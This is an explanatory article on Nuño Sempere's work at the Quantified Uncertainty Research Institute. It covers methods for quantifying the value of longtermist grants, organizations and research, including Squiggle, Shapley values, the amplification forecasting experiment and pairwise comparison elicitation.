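# Nuño Sempere's research at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute

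## QURI and the aim of Sempere's work there

Nuño Sempere is a forecaster and researcher who worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, from about 2020 to 2023. In most of that work, Sempere tried to quantify things that funders usually judge intuitively, such as how much good an organization does, what a grant achieved, how valuable a research paper is, and whether a forecasting question is worth spending time on. Sempere also wrote a monthly newsletter on forecasting and belongs to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters.

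QURI was founded in 2019. According to its *About* page, it aims to advance forecasting and "epistemics" (roughly, how people form and check their beliefs) to benefit humanity's long-term future. It does this by writing research and making software. QURI's *Team* page lists Ozzie Gooen, a programmer and researcher who previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as executive director. In November 2021, Gooen described QURI as "just the two of us now", meaning himself and Sempere. By June 2022, QURI had received over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page.

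### Why longtermist funders had no GiveWell

Both of them worked within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority and therefore fund work on problems like AI safety and preventing extreme pandemics.

Donors to global health could turn to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell estimates each charity's results in units that suit it, such as malaria deaths averted, then converts them into doublings of a person's yearly consumption. Saving a child under five counts as much as doubling consumption for 117 people. The method is expensive. Sempere (2022) noted in *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions* that GiveWell spent around $8.5 million in 2020, though it moved hundreds of millions of dollars as a result.

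In 2021 nobody published comparisons of this kind for longtermist projects. A grant that lowers the chance of human extinction may have its effect decades from now, and even then nobody can count the extinctions that failed to happen. The nearest thing was a yearly review of AI safety organizations by a writer using the name Larks, who did not put figures on their value. Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, tried to see how far a quantified format would go and came away without GiveWell-style numbers. Funders did not even know how much good the last longtermist dollar did, so they had no bar against which to hold a new grant. (Sempere was unsure whether Open Philanthropy, a large funder of such work, kept more serious calculations in private.)

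The gap remained two years later, when Eevee (2023) asked the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* Gooen answered that a few funders supplied nearly all the money, that few strong candidates wanted the job, and that people in the field were on friendly terms and had few candid reviews. Another commenter, CEvans, thought there was a more fundamental problem, which was that longtermist work has no concrete feedback loops, so any rating implicitly depends on the rater's worldview.

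Jeff Kaufman, who works on the early detection of pandemics, found this much too strong, because projects have earlier steps that people can test, such as how well a team can spot a known pathogen in sequencing data. CEvans agreed that such tests give feedback but didn't think they settled much. To estimate the effect of better detection on the risk of catastrophe, an evaluator still has to guess how likely the next terrible pandemic is to come from a known pathogen and how much an early warning would help.

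### Narrow units and conversion factors

Sempere proposed splitting that long inference into pieces. An evaluator first measures a project in a narrow unit that fits its type, then applies conversion factors to reach more general units. Climate scientists already do this when they count a tonne of methane as thirty tonnes of carbon dioxide over a hundred years. The measurement in the narrow unit includes uncertainty about how much of something a project produced, and the conversion factor includes uncertainty about how good that thing is compared with other things. Where no natural unit exists, an evaluator can create one through comparisons, for example by calling a middling paper one "quality adjusted paper" and rating other papers as multiples of it. Sempere also built a web app, the utility function extractor, for such comparisons.

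People deciding where to donate or work on longtermist causes had to rely on status, network effects or expert opinion. Sempere wanted to give them estimates whose parts others could inspect and dispute. In a July 2023 blog post, Sempere described the focus of the QURI years as estimating impact "in a more hardcore way, and for more speculative domains" than effective altruists had done before.

Sempere answered the criticism that expected-value calculations can mislead by arguing that they don't have to be perfect, only better than whatever people would have used instead. Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, made the same case in the 2023 thread with two deliberately rough calculations. In the first, a campaign for a law on frontier AI has a 4% chance of success, and the law would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, so the campaign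 is worth 0.04 × 0.01, or 400 "microdooms" (millionths of a catastrophe averted). The second estimates the value of a year of work by an average trainee in AI safety research. Larsen supposed that 3,000 person-years had so far solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it was half of what survival requires, which makes the trainee's year worth 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or about 1.7 microdooms.

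Larsen called both estimates terrible but still thought them better than nothing, and they do at least expose the assumptions. However, Larsen also allowed that a badly drafted law might raise the risk by five points. In that case the campaign with the higher score would do harm, and more careful multiplication would not reveal it. Sempere's standard is whether estimates lead to better decisions than intuition would have. That seems the right standard, but it is hard to apply here because judging whether a decision was better requires the measurement that was missing in the first place.

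Funders also had to act on the numbers. Sempere (2021), in *Pathways to impact for forecasting and evaluation*, expected evaluations to do most of their good by shifting money and labor between projects, and worried that readers might rely too much on noisy ratings. He was less worried about getting funders interested, since they seemed keen to pay for evaluations. A commenter, Linch, was not convinced, because a funder can pay for an evaluation on the off-chance that it proves useful and still be unwilling to change direction because of it.

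### The amplification experiment

Careful evaluation takes a trusted person a lot of time, which is a serious obstacle when there are hundreds of grants to rate. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes an experiment that gave hope of getting around this. The first part introduces the experiment and the second reports it in detail, and Sempere lists both among his own research. In this method, a crowd predicts what a trusted evaluator would conclude, and the evaluator then answers only a random few of the questions. Forecasters who don't know which questions will count have a reason to try on all of them, so ten real evaluations could in principle support a hundred predicted ones, if the prize money grows proportionally. The word "amplification" comes from Paul Christiano's work on AI alignment.

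The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher with a public record of spot-checking the claims in books. She took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialization in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favorable to industry than the continent's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first guess as a probability distribution. Forecasters then predicted the distribution she would give after about 45 minutes of research, and earned money according to how far they beat the crowd's average. The first group was 19 people from EA and forecasting circles, and the organizers later added a group of paid online crowdworkers. Van Nostrand drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours judging them. She could see the forecasters' sources and arguments while she worked, but she saw their opinions and numbers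 only afterwards, and then changed none of her answers.

The organizers graded predictions with a logarithmic score, where zero is perfect. The simple average of the 19 forecasters scored about −0.5, roughly what someone gets for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses scored about −4, as if she had given a 5% chance to something that happened, and the crowdworkers did about as badly.

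The crowd could predict the evaluator, but not yet cheaply. Counting the value of everyone's time except the organizers', a prediction from the 19 forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Per unit of resources, the forecasters returned a little over 70% of what she did. The organizers had set out to show that such prediction was possible, not that it saved money. They found one sign that it might be made cheaper, since most of the information came from the first two predictions on each question.

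That sign is hard to interpret, though. The first person to predict was often one of the best, and the organizers suspected that much of the gain came from averaging a few distributions, which widened them. Mixing in a flat distribution, which takes no knowledge of history, would have improved the forecasts further. The crowd may therefore have been partly correcting overconfidence in a three-minute guess. Van Nostrand had also read the forecasters' evidence before she judged, which could have moved her answers toward theirs. In two earlier runs, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, forecasters had predicted her evaluations poorly.

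Moving from history to grants adds another difficulty, which the organizers explained using the example of a venture capitalist. A crowd that always predicts "no investment" may be right 99 times in 100 but miss the one company that makes nearly all the money. Rewarding average accuracy would therefore be a mistake if a few grants do most of the good.

The idea remained a plan. Sempere listed it among the ways to scale up evaluation but judged that forecasting systems were still too weak to do it reliably. *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future* (2022) describes a version for funders in which, before a grant is made, forecasters predict what a team of evaluators will conclude five years later about how much it reduced existential risk. It also says that the existing setups were not ready.

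### Guesstimate, Foretold, Metaforecast and Squiggle

The experiment ran on Foretold, a QURI platform where people can make many private predictions and enter a whole distribution instead of the single probability that most forecasting sites accept. Guesstimate, an older tool that Gooen founded in 2016, works like a spreadsheet whose cells hold ranges. It draws a random value from every range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Metaforecast is Sempere's search engine for forecasts, which gathers predictions from many platforms and gives them a crude quality rating from one to five. In *Forecasting*, a list of his own work, Sempere puts it under research from the QURI period and before.

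Squiggle is QURI's programming language for calculating with probability distributions. Its basic expression is a range, such as `1 to 10`. This produces a lognormal distribution with a 90% confidence interval from 1 to 10, meaning that the estimator gives a 5% chance to values below 1 and a 5% chance to values above 10. A lognormal distribution is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies by a fixed amount instead of adding one.

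The median is the geometric mean of the interval's endpoints, √(1 × 10), or about 3.2. The mean is higher, about 4.0, because rare values as large as 20 or 30 pull it up, while values below the median can't fall below 0. If the logarithm of the quantity has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). Here σ is ln(10) ÷ 3.29, or 0.70, since a 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations.

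The gap between the mean and the median grows when ranges multiply. Sempere (2022), in *Simple estimation examples in Squiggle*, estimated the yearly chance of a nuclear explosion in London from three factors: the chance of a direct confrontation between NATO and Russia (`0.005 to 0.05`), the chance that such a confrontation leads to the use of nuclear weapons in Europe (`0.01 to 0.2`), and the chance that they are then used on London (`0.05 to 0.3`). The mean of the product is about 0.02% a year, and the median is under 0.009%. The mean is the right figure for deciding whether to leave the city, because it gives full weight to the unlikely bad cases.

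Longtermist ranges are far wider than these, and every conversion from a narrow unit to a general one widens them again. Sempere argued that two very uncertain things can still have a clear order. In his example, organization A produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of value for a given amount of resources, and organization B produces between 0.01 and 1,000. If the ranges are read as independent lognormals, they overlap heavily, but A produces more value than B about 85% of the time.

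The ranking is more reliable than the numbers behind it. A's median is 1,000, but its mean is nearly 7 million, well above the top of its 90% interval. This happens with any lognormal whose 90% interval has an upper bound more than about 50,000 times its lower bound. The mean then depends mostly on outcomes that the estimator gave less than a one-in-twenty chance and probably thought about least. A lognormal also can't take negative values, so anyone who believes that a grant may have done harm has to add that possibility separately.

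### Counterfactual and Shapley value

After estimating what a project achieved, an evaluator still has to decide how much credit each participant gets. One measure is counterfactual value, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that participant. Another is the Shapley value, from game theory, which divides the total by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined.

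In the post *Shapley Values: Better Than Counterfactuals*, Sempere argues that Shapley values are a better way to assign credit than counterfactual values. Suppose a project worth 100 needs money from two funders and fails if either stays away. Each funder's counterfactual value is 100, so together they get credit for 200. The Shapley value averages what a funder adds by joining first, which is 0, and by joining second, which is 100. Each funder therefore gets 50, and the credit adds up to the project's worth.

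## Evaluating organizations and grants from public information

### Early grants of the Long-Term Future Fund

Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (June 2021) reviews how 23 grants turned out. The Long-Term Future Fund pays for longtermist projects, many of them speculative and run by one person. It made these grants in November 2018 and April 2019, so the grantees had at least two years to produce something before the review.

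Gooen had suggested the review. For each grantee, Sempere briefly searched Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. He contacted hardly anyone, partly to save effort and partly to find out how much he could learn from public information. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

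| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing at first, though perhaps right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes. Counting every grant in the table that did at least as well as expected gives a higher rate, 11 of 23, or 48%. Excluding the six grants he could learn little about raises it to 65%, but those six received more money than any other group. When he followed up on some grants, he learned that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so finding nothing was weak evidence that a grant had failed.

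Sempere published only two of the individual evaluations. One was of Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment and got $39,000. Miles's nine videos since the grant had averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000, and Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year. Miles also got about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, which lowers the fund's share of the credit (its Shapley value), but even 30 cents a view seemed cheap to Sempere. He rated the grant more successful than expected, though he couldn't say whether viewers went on to become researchers or donors, which is probably what matters most. The other evaluation was of a community hub in Moscow, and it relied heavily on the organizer's own account.

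Sempere (2021), in *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community*, explained why the rest stayed private. He had weighed five options, from publishing everything to publishing only the summary, and chose the one that seemed least risky. A negative review could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk and failed, and a mistaken one would be worse. But keeping the rest private meant that outside readers couldn't catch errors. He later counted two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones in the review of 24 grants (the table has 23).

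Sempere also had a financial tie to the fund. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report, it awarded him $41,337 for a year of research, some of it with Gooen, about seven months before the review came out. Oliver Habryka, who had led the fund during the rounds under review, was still one of its managers. Sempere left five other grants, worth $195,000, out of the review because of perceived conflicts of interest. The tie gave him a reason to be lenient, though his ratings don't look especially lenient.

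### Twelve organizations and no ranking

Later that month, Sempere turned from grants to organizations with *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, which covers twelve of them. Most entries start with how sure he was, followed by the questions someone would have to answer to quantify the organization's impact, and then his tentative answers. For the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, he asked whether its influence led to actual policy and whether its work might feed an arms race in AI. He also entered 27 of his own predictions in Foretold. The project took perhaps two weeks to a month of part-time work.

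Sempere had hoped to produce estimates like GiveWell's, though far less certain. That would have required him to quantify the open questions for every organization and convert the answers into a common unit. He mentioned one candidate, the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal longtermist future, but nobody knew how many microtopias a testimony to Congress was worth. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, used its own unit, the number of career plans it had changed, but believed that this captured only a minority of its value. Sempere had found that measuring one part of an impact and scaling it up led to large errors.

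When Sempere couldn't judge an organization's work himself, he relied on other people's judgment. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in 2021, which did much to persuade him that CSET was a good bet. He relied mostly on status for the Future of Humanity Institute, which was too big for a quick review. This is reasonable for someone short of time, but it means the evaluation can't serve as an independent check on Open Philanthropy, because it is based partly on Open Philanthropy's own opinion.

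Readers then supplied facts that the websites lacked. Sempere had wondered whether the Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity team was too small. David Manheim, a contractor for the team, said it was larger than its web page suggested. Sempere had also called the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent extreme suffering, fairly disconnected from other longtermist groups. Michael Aird, a former fellow there, replied with a list of people who had moved between the Center and those groups. Gooen valued such comments but expected them to skew positive, since people with bad experiences might not want to offend anyone.

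### The ALLFED model

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) researches how to feed people after a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war that blocks sunlight. It used a Guesstimate model of its own impact to compare the value of preparing for a full-scale nuclear war, and for other catastrophes that kill a tenth of the population, with that of work on AI risk. With ALLFED's inputs, the model gave about a 95% chance that an extra dollar would do more good in ALLFED's area than in AI risk work, and about a 60% chance for the hundred-millionth dollar.

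Sempere kept the model and changed the inputs he disagreed with. ALLFED assumed that $30 million to $200 million of preparation would undo 3% to 50% of the long-term damage from a nuclear war. Sempere assumed 0% to 5%, at a cost of $50 million to $50 billion. With his inputs, the 95% fell to about 50% and the 60% to 15%, although he thought the 15% was too low. He no longer trusted ALLFED's 95%, but he still considered 50% pretty good because the case for this kind of work still held under much more pessimistic assumptions.

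David Denkenberger replied for ALLFED that Sempere had counted the wrong costs. He said ALLFED wanted to pay for research and planning in advance, and countries would convert paper factories to make food only after a catastrophe, so the billions needed for that conversion didn't belong in the cost of preparing.

Denkenberger also suspected a misreading. Sempere had doubted that anyone could affect 3% to 50% of humanity's entire future, but the percentage applied only to the loss from a war. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next 30 years, such a war would destroy 10% of humanity's long-term potential, and preparation would undo half of that loss. The gain in long-term potential is then:

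10% × 10% × 50% = 0.5 percentage points

Sempere conceded that he had probably been getting this wrong and raised his upper figure from 5% to 15%. He changed the Guesstimate model but not the post, so the 50% in the post predates the correction.

They still disagreed widely. Denkenberger's example used the top of ALLFED's range. With Sempere's new maximum of 15%, the same calculation gives 0.15 points, and with ALLFED's minimum of 3% it gives 0.03. Sempere also thought his figures should perhaps be 2 to 10 times lower for the cheaper plan Denkenberger described, because institutions would ignore or forget much of the preparation. He imagined someone in 1980 with $100 million who knew that a pandemic or financial crisis would come within a century, but not the details. He doubted this person could have reduced the harm from COVID-19 or the 2008 crash by more than 10%.

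Denkenberger thought the comparison was unfair. Billions of dollars had already gone into pandemic preparedness, while ALLFED could find nobody preparing to feed populations through a catastrophe lasting several years, and the first money spent on a problem tends to do the most good. This is a strong argument that useful work remained, but a weaker one that anyone would remember the plans decades later. Denkenberger suggested spending some of the money on keeping institutions up to date as staff left.

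Sempere also doubted whether ALLFED did its work well. He had no model for this, only the impressions of colleagues and collaborators, some of whom thought ALLFED wasn't particularly competent, and he asked for an assessment by independent experts. He also reported that ALLFED hadn't answered his questions about its budget and staff. ALLFED could find no such inquiry, and he had probably confused its web domain with another one.

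### Counting researchers and votes

For the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, Sempere skimmed the past research of the people on its team page and sorted them by hand. He counted about 5 researchers as aligned with his longtermist priorities, 4 as uncertain, and 14 as unaligned or unproductive. His post quoted people who had read a draft and called this "almost unfairly subjective". He later said that CSER's leaders presumably knew more than he did and rated it more highly, so he should probably have averaged their view with his own.

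The inputs to the ALLFED model were subjective too, but Denkenberger could see them and say which were wrong. CSER couldn't make similar corrections because Sempere didn't explain how he had classified each person. Counting people also gives every researcher equal weight, but Sempere thought CSER had a small group of strong researchers, and they might account for most of its value.

For LessWrong, he converted votes into research time. He assumed, as a rough approximation, that 100 votes on posts equal two weeks of a researcher's work. The site's posts received 40,000 votes in 2020, which makes 800 weeks, or about 15 years of research, from a staff of around six. (Sempere got 17 years, because he counted the 800 weeks as 200 months.)

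This estimate is also crude, but readers can see which assumptions to dispute. If 100 votes represent less than about four days of work, the six staff members would have produced more by doing research themselves. Sempere mainly questioned whether people would have written the posts elsewhere. Employees of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, wrote around a quarter of the most upvoted posts, and they would presumably have done research anyway. But the commenter steve2152 had started posting while he had a full-time job, young children and no obvious credentials. He had since become a full-time AI safety researcher and had no idea how he would have got into the field without LessWrong.

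### Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants

The next year, *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (Sempere, 2022), a QURI project, examined a field that does have a common unit, the QALY, or a year of life in full health. Open Philanthropy had given about $200 million to criminal justice reform in the US between 2013 and 2021. Sempere's Squiggle model multiplies the number of prisoners by the share that reform would free, the QALYs lost per year in prison (0.2 to 6), the years by which the money brings reform forward (5 to 50), the chance of success (1% to 10%), and the funder's share of the credit. It then divides a cost of $2 billion to $20 billion by the result to get a cost per QALY.

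The average modeled cost of criminal justice reform was $76,000 per QALY. Commenters pointed out that this was the wrong average because it is dominated by the random draws in which reform achieves almost nothing. Dividing the average cost by the average benefit gives $8,160. A similar model of the Against Malaria Foundation gave $245, so criminal justice reform still looked about 33 times less cost-effective. The correction mattered more for the best projects in the field. Sempere had estimated about $5,000 per QALY for closing the Rikers Island jail in New York, against $900 for giving cash to poor people abroad. The corrected figures were $837 and $690, which are close given how rough the inputs were. The main model also left out reoffending and the money that governments save by imprisoning fewer people.

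Open Philanthropy's staff read the review before publication. They welcomed the criticism but disputed several points, above all the charge that the funder had spent another $100 million after realizing in 2019 that other causes were better. They replied that a slow exit helps grantees and new hires trust a funder, and that grants seemed to surge in 2019 only because Open Philanthropy records multi-year grants in full at the start. In *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, Open Philanthropy had also said it hoped the program would raise enough from other funders to achieve more on its own. The two sides disagreed less about whether other causes were better than about how much better they were. In a 2020 interview that Sempere quotes, the program's head, Chloe Cockburn, roughly estimated that it did a quarter as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities.

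### The dispute over a longtermist evaluator

Sempere wanted the narrow units and conversion factors in *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions* to make comparisons like this one possible for longtermist projects. The fourth step is to resolve or quantify the big questions that comparisons depend on, such as how much animals matter compared with people and how heavily to discount the future. Sempere suggested software that lets users enter their own answers and see how the results change. The fifth step is to do many more evaluations at lower cost.

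One commenter objected that the worst of these questions can make a good project look harmful, and that another consideration may then reverse the conclusion, with no sign of when the reversals will stop. An honest estimate might then span seven or more orders of magnitude and include negative values, and most people would just look at the mean. Sempere answered that people who rely on intuition have the same problem, and that quantification makes it visible. He also thought that better evaluation could at least rule out obvious dead ends, such as the criminal justice grants. But QALYs already exist in that field, so the example doesn't show that the method would work for longtermist projects.

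A grantmaker at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement, could imagine finding such evaluations either very useful or too brittle and speculative to use. The grantmaker still thought they were worth trying and would probably have supported paying for reviews of the fund's past grants.

Many replies in the 2023 thread that Eevee started were about whether anyone would use the results. Larks had stopped the yearly reviews of AI safety organizations after 2021, because they had come to take a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and it was never clear how many people they helped. Joel Becker had taken early steps toward an evaluator and found that funders' lack of interest held it back. Another commenter, Jason, thought roughly the top fifth of longtermist organizations would get funding anyway, so recommending them would make little difference. Gooen noted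 that money was becoming scarcer, which made it a better time to try. Sempere thought it had been a mistake not to invest more in longtermist evaluation seven years earlier.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, was developing evaluation methods for fields such as climate change and nuclear risk, though much of the work didn't yet include numbers. Nottingham (2025), in *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, spent about 20 hours exploring whether Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, could play GiveWell's role. She divided more than 50 organizations into those that develop checks AI systems must pass and those that try to make the systems themselves safer. She narrowed the second group to 13 nonprofits whose work might apply to superintelligent AI. Six of them were publicly seeking donations, and she was unsure how to rank them.

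Nottingham also described a problem that Sempere's reviews had not dealt with. A small donor who finds a promising project has to wonder whether large funders already turned it down for a good reason, and they rarely publish their reasons. In the thread that Trazzi (2025) started with *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Austin Chen of Manifund thought large funders had little incentive to explain their rejections, because Open Philanthropy would have its money either way and publishing could only expose it to criticism.

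Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had worked at GiveWell before that, gave other reasons in the same thread. Estimates in AI safety go out of date quickly, because a line of research can go out of fashion within a few years and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. GiveWell, by contrast, can draw on slow research, and Zabel mentioned one study that took eight years from start to publication. Zabel also thought that fewer small donors would act on the results. Neel Nanda saw some promise in evaluators stating their worldview at the start and claiming that their estimates hold only for people who share it.

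*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a more recent post, starts from assumptions chosen to be skeptical about AI risk and still values an additional early-career researcher at a few million dollars a year in GiveWell-equivalent terms. The estimate is for a type of career, so it doesn't help a donor choose between organizations.

In April 2026, someone in Trazzi's thread asked what Manifund had published. Chen pointed to one analysis, on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety YouTubers, and Manifund had no others planned or in progress. Sempere had calculated a cost per view for this kind of grantee in 2021.

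## Measuring the value of research and grants by comparison

Sempere first tried comparing projects by himself. In *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work*, Sempere (2020) rated each project partly by intuition, checking that he would be willing to trade projects at the ratios his scores implied. A few months later, in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, Sempere (2021) rated posts by different people in a similar way, often scoring a post separately from the project it described. His unit was the quality-adjusted research paper, or QARP. On his scale, a thoughtful comment is worth about 0.0001 QARPs, an excellent blog post 0.01, a particularly valuable paper 1, and Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory 1,000 or more.

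Readers found significant errors in three of the ten entries. Sempere had judged a hiring round at the Effective Altruism Foundation harmful, because it used up applicants' time and led to no lasting hire. Misha Yagudin replied that the foundation had learned a lot from it and had moved to London partly as a result. Another reader said that a post criticizing the climate charity Cool Earth had been more influential than Sempere thought, and a third described how a report that was positive about ALLFED could have done harm. Sempere called the error rate "quite brutal" and noted that it was only a lower bound. (There was at least one more slip. The text values a project on meat alternatives at 0 to 0.02 QARPs, and the summary table at 0.001 to 0.05.)

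He also had no way to calibrate himself. Forecasters can check their predictions when questions resolve, but no later event shows how many QARPs a post was worth. Sempere could only compare his intuitions with other people's.

### How the utility function extractor works

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) collected EA researchers' intuitions about the value of research with the utility function extractor, in which users see two items and estimate how many times as valuable one is as the other. Users compare many different pairs, rather than comparing everything with one fixed item, because this makes inconsistencies visible.

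The app chooses the pairs by merge sort, a standard sorting method that splits a list into small groups, orders each group, and merges them by repeatedly comparing the items at their ends. Fifteen items form 105 pairs, but one user had to judge fewer than 40. The method also rules out loops, in which a user prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, though the ratios may still be inconsistent.

To build a scale, the app gives one item the value 1 and follows chains of comparisons from every other item to that one. It uses only monotonic chains, where each step goes down in value or each step goes up. In Sempere's example, three chains lead from B to the reference item A. One goes through two other items and implies that B is worth 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 times as much as A. Another goes through one item and implies 5 × 4 = 20, and the direct comparison gives 25. The app takes the geometric mean:

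(60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 31

This rule gives a long chain of guesses the same weight as a direct answer, and it ignores any chain that goes up and then down. Suppose a user says A is twice as valuable as B, B is ten times as valuable as C, and A is five times as valuable as C. A has two chains to C, which give values of 20 and 5, and their geometric mean is 10. B has only its direct comparison, which also gives 10, because the chain through A goes up first. The app then rates A and B as equal, although the user said A was twice as valuable.

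Ryan Carey, commenting on the post, suggested placing the items on a logarithmic scale so that the squared differences between the scale and the user's answers are as small as possible. If C is worth 1, and *a* and *b* are the logarithms of the values of A and B, this means minimizing:

(*a* − *b* − log 2)² + (*b* − log 10)² + (*a* − log 5)²

| Ratio | User's answer | Path mean | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
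| A to B | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| B to C | 10 | 10 | 6.3 |
| A to C | 5 | 10 | 7.9 |

The user's answers disagree by a factor of four (20 versus 5). Least squares spreads the disagreement evenly, changing each answer by a factor of about 1.6, and keeps A ahead of B.

Jonas Moss's *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (2022) derives the same calculation from a statistical model. Moss assumed that each answer equals the true ratio, as the user sees it, multiplied by a random error. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so ordinary linear regression can estimate the values. The regression also gives a confidence interval for each item and a measure of how noisy each person's answers are. It works even if the answers contain loops, so Moss saw no statistical reason to prevent them. He also advised users not to try to be consistent, because trying makes each answer depend on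 earlier ones.

### Six researchers and fifteen works

In March 2022, Sempere reported on a trial of the app by six researchers: Gooen, Yagudin, Linch Zhang, Jaime Sevilla, Gavin Leech and Fin Moorhouse. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 works, ranging from an EA Forum comment to Shannon's paper. Sempere had hoped to use their combined answers as a unit of research value. Forecasters could then predict how highly the group would rate a new project, and a funder could pay for it accordingly.

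The six ranked the works in a fairly similar order but disagreed greatly about how much more valuable some were than others. Moorhouse valued the work he ranked highest at about 100,000 times the one he ranked lowest (5.1 orders of magnitude). For Leech the ratio was about 4 trillion (12.6 orders of magnitude), and the average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Leech defended such ratios in the comments. He compared a short wiki entry on the Center for Election Science with *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He guessed that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, dealt with an issue over 1,000 times less important, and had 1,000 times fewer new points, which gives a factor of 100 billion. The argument is clear, but it assumes that value is proportional to all three quantities, and an error in any of them changes the total by the same factor.

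Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. A chain of Yagudin's answers implied that one work was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared them directly, he said 33 times. Leech paid particular attention to consistency, and Sempere described him as generally consistent, but two of the works he compared differed in value by a factor of 10 by one route through his comparisons and 50,000 by another.

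Moss later reanalyzed the data. For five of the six researchers, answers were typically off by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. For Leech the factor was about 9, but it fell to 2.4 after Moss removed four outlying answers. The six researchers' values had an agreement score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, which impressed Moss. But the score probably overstates their agreement, because the list runs from a forum comment to the founding paper of information theory, and people can score well by agreeing about the extremes. A funder usually has to choose between things that are much more alike.

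Averaging reduces random errors, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. Zhang objected that he had very little intuition for what a piece of research had changed unless he had thought about it deeply. He argued that most of the impact comes through a few specific routes. For example, information theory may have arrived early enough to favor more dangerous approaches to AI. He added that this objection might just be an excuse for his own poor rankings. Some participants were also unsure what "value" meant. Someone who asks how soon another person would have invented information theory will give Shannon's paper a much lower value than someone who counts everything built on it.

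The list also included two works by Zhang. He rated one, a question about low-information priors, much higher than the others did, and Yagudin didn't think it was that valuable. But Zhang's rating of his other work was at the lower end of the group's, so this doesn't look like simple favoritism.

Leech suggested that the researchers discuss their largest disagreements and then rate the works again. He thought many disagreements would arise because one person knew a fact that another didn't, such as how many buyers of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* had read it.

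### Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants

Sempere's next experiment included such a discussion. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, published in September 2022, reported how six people valued nine grants. Leech, Yagudin, Gooen and Sevilla took part again, joined by Daniel Filan and an anonymous participant. Sempere asked for the counterfactual value of each grant, which could be small even for an excellent project if someone else would have funded it.

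Participants valued the grants in two ways. They used the extractor, which now accepted ranges as well as single numbers. They also used a tree of comparisons, comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same type and then the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour, then divided roughly 100 points of value among them.

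The two methods often gave incompatible answers. Five people used both for all nine grants, which makes 45 pairs of 90% confidence intervals, and in 19 pairs the intervals did not overlap. One person accounted for six of these and another for one. If the intervals were accurate, each would miss the true value 10% of the time. Two intervals that don't overlap can't both contain the true value, so at most 20% of pairs, or 9 of the 45, should fail to overlap. The participants were therefore much too confident in at least one of the methods. Sempere also thought the ranges were too narrow, and suspected that some people had estimated a grant's expected value and others its actual value.

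Grants that might have done harm caused a separate problem, because the geometric mean doesn't work with negative numbers. If one person values a grant at −2 and another at 8, the product is −16, which has no real square root. If they value it at −2 and −8, the result is +4, even though both think the grant was harmful. The question also becomes confusing, because if two grants are harmful, the one that is "twice as valuable" is the worse one. Sempere could avoid the averaging problem by mixing the distributions, but this took more computation and didn't make the question clearer.

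After the discussion, the estimates mostly agreed. For a grant to Oxford for research on the global politics of AI, the six final ranges were −16 to 54, 0.1 to 1,000, 20 to 180, 23 to 233, 41 to 124 and 48 to 90. All six include the values between 48 and 54, but the widest range would overlap with almost any estimate. Sempere considered the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, since people may have shared useful knowledge or just given in to social pressure. He suggested having a separate group value the same grants independently. One participant thought that people had converged by using common sense and moving points between grants, and that the pairwise comparisons had contributed little.

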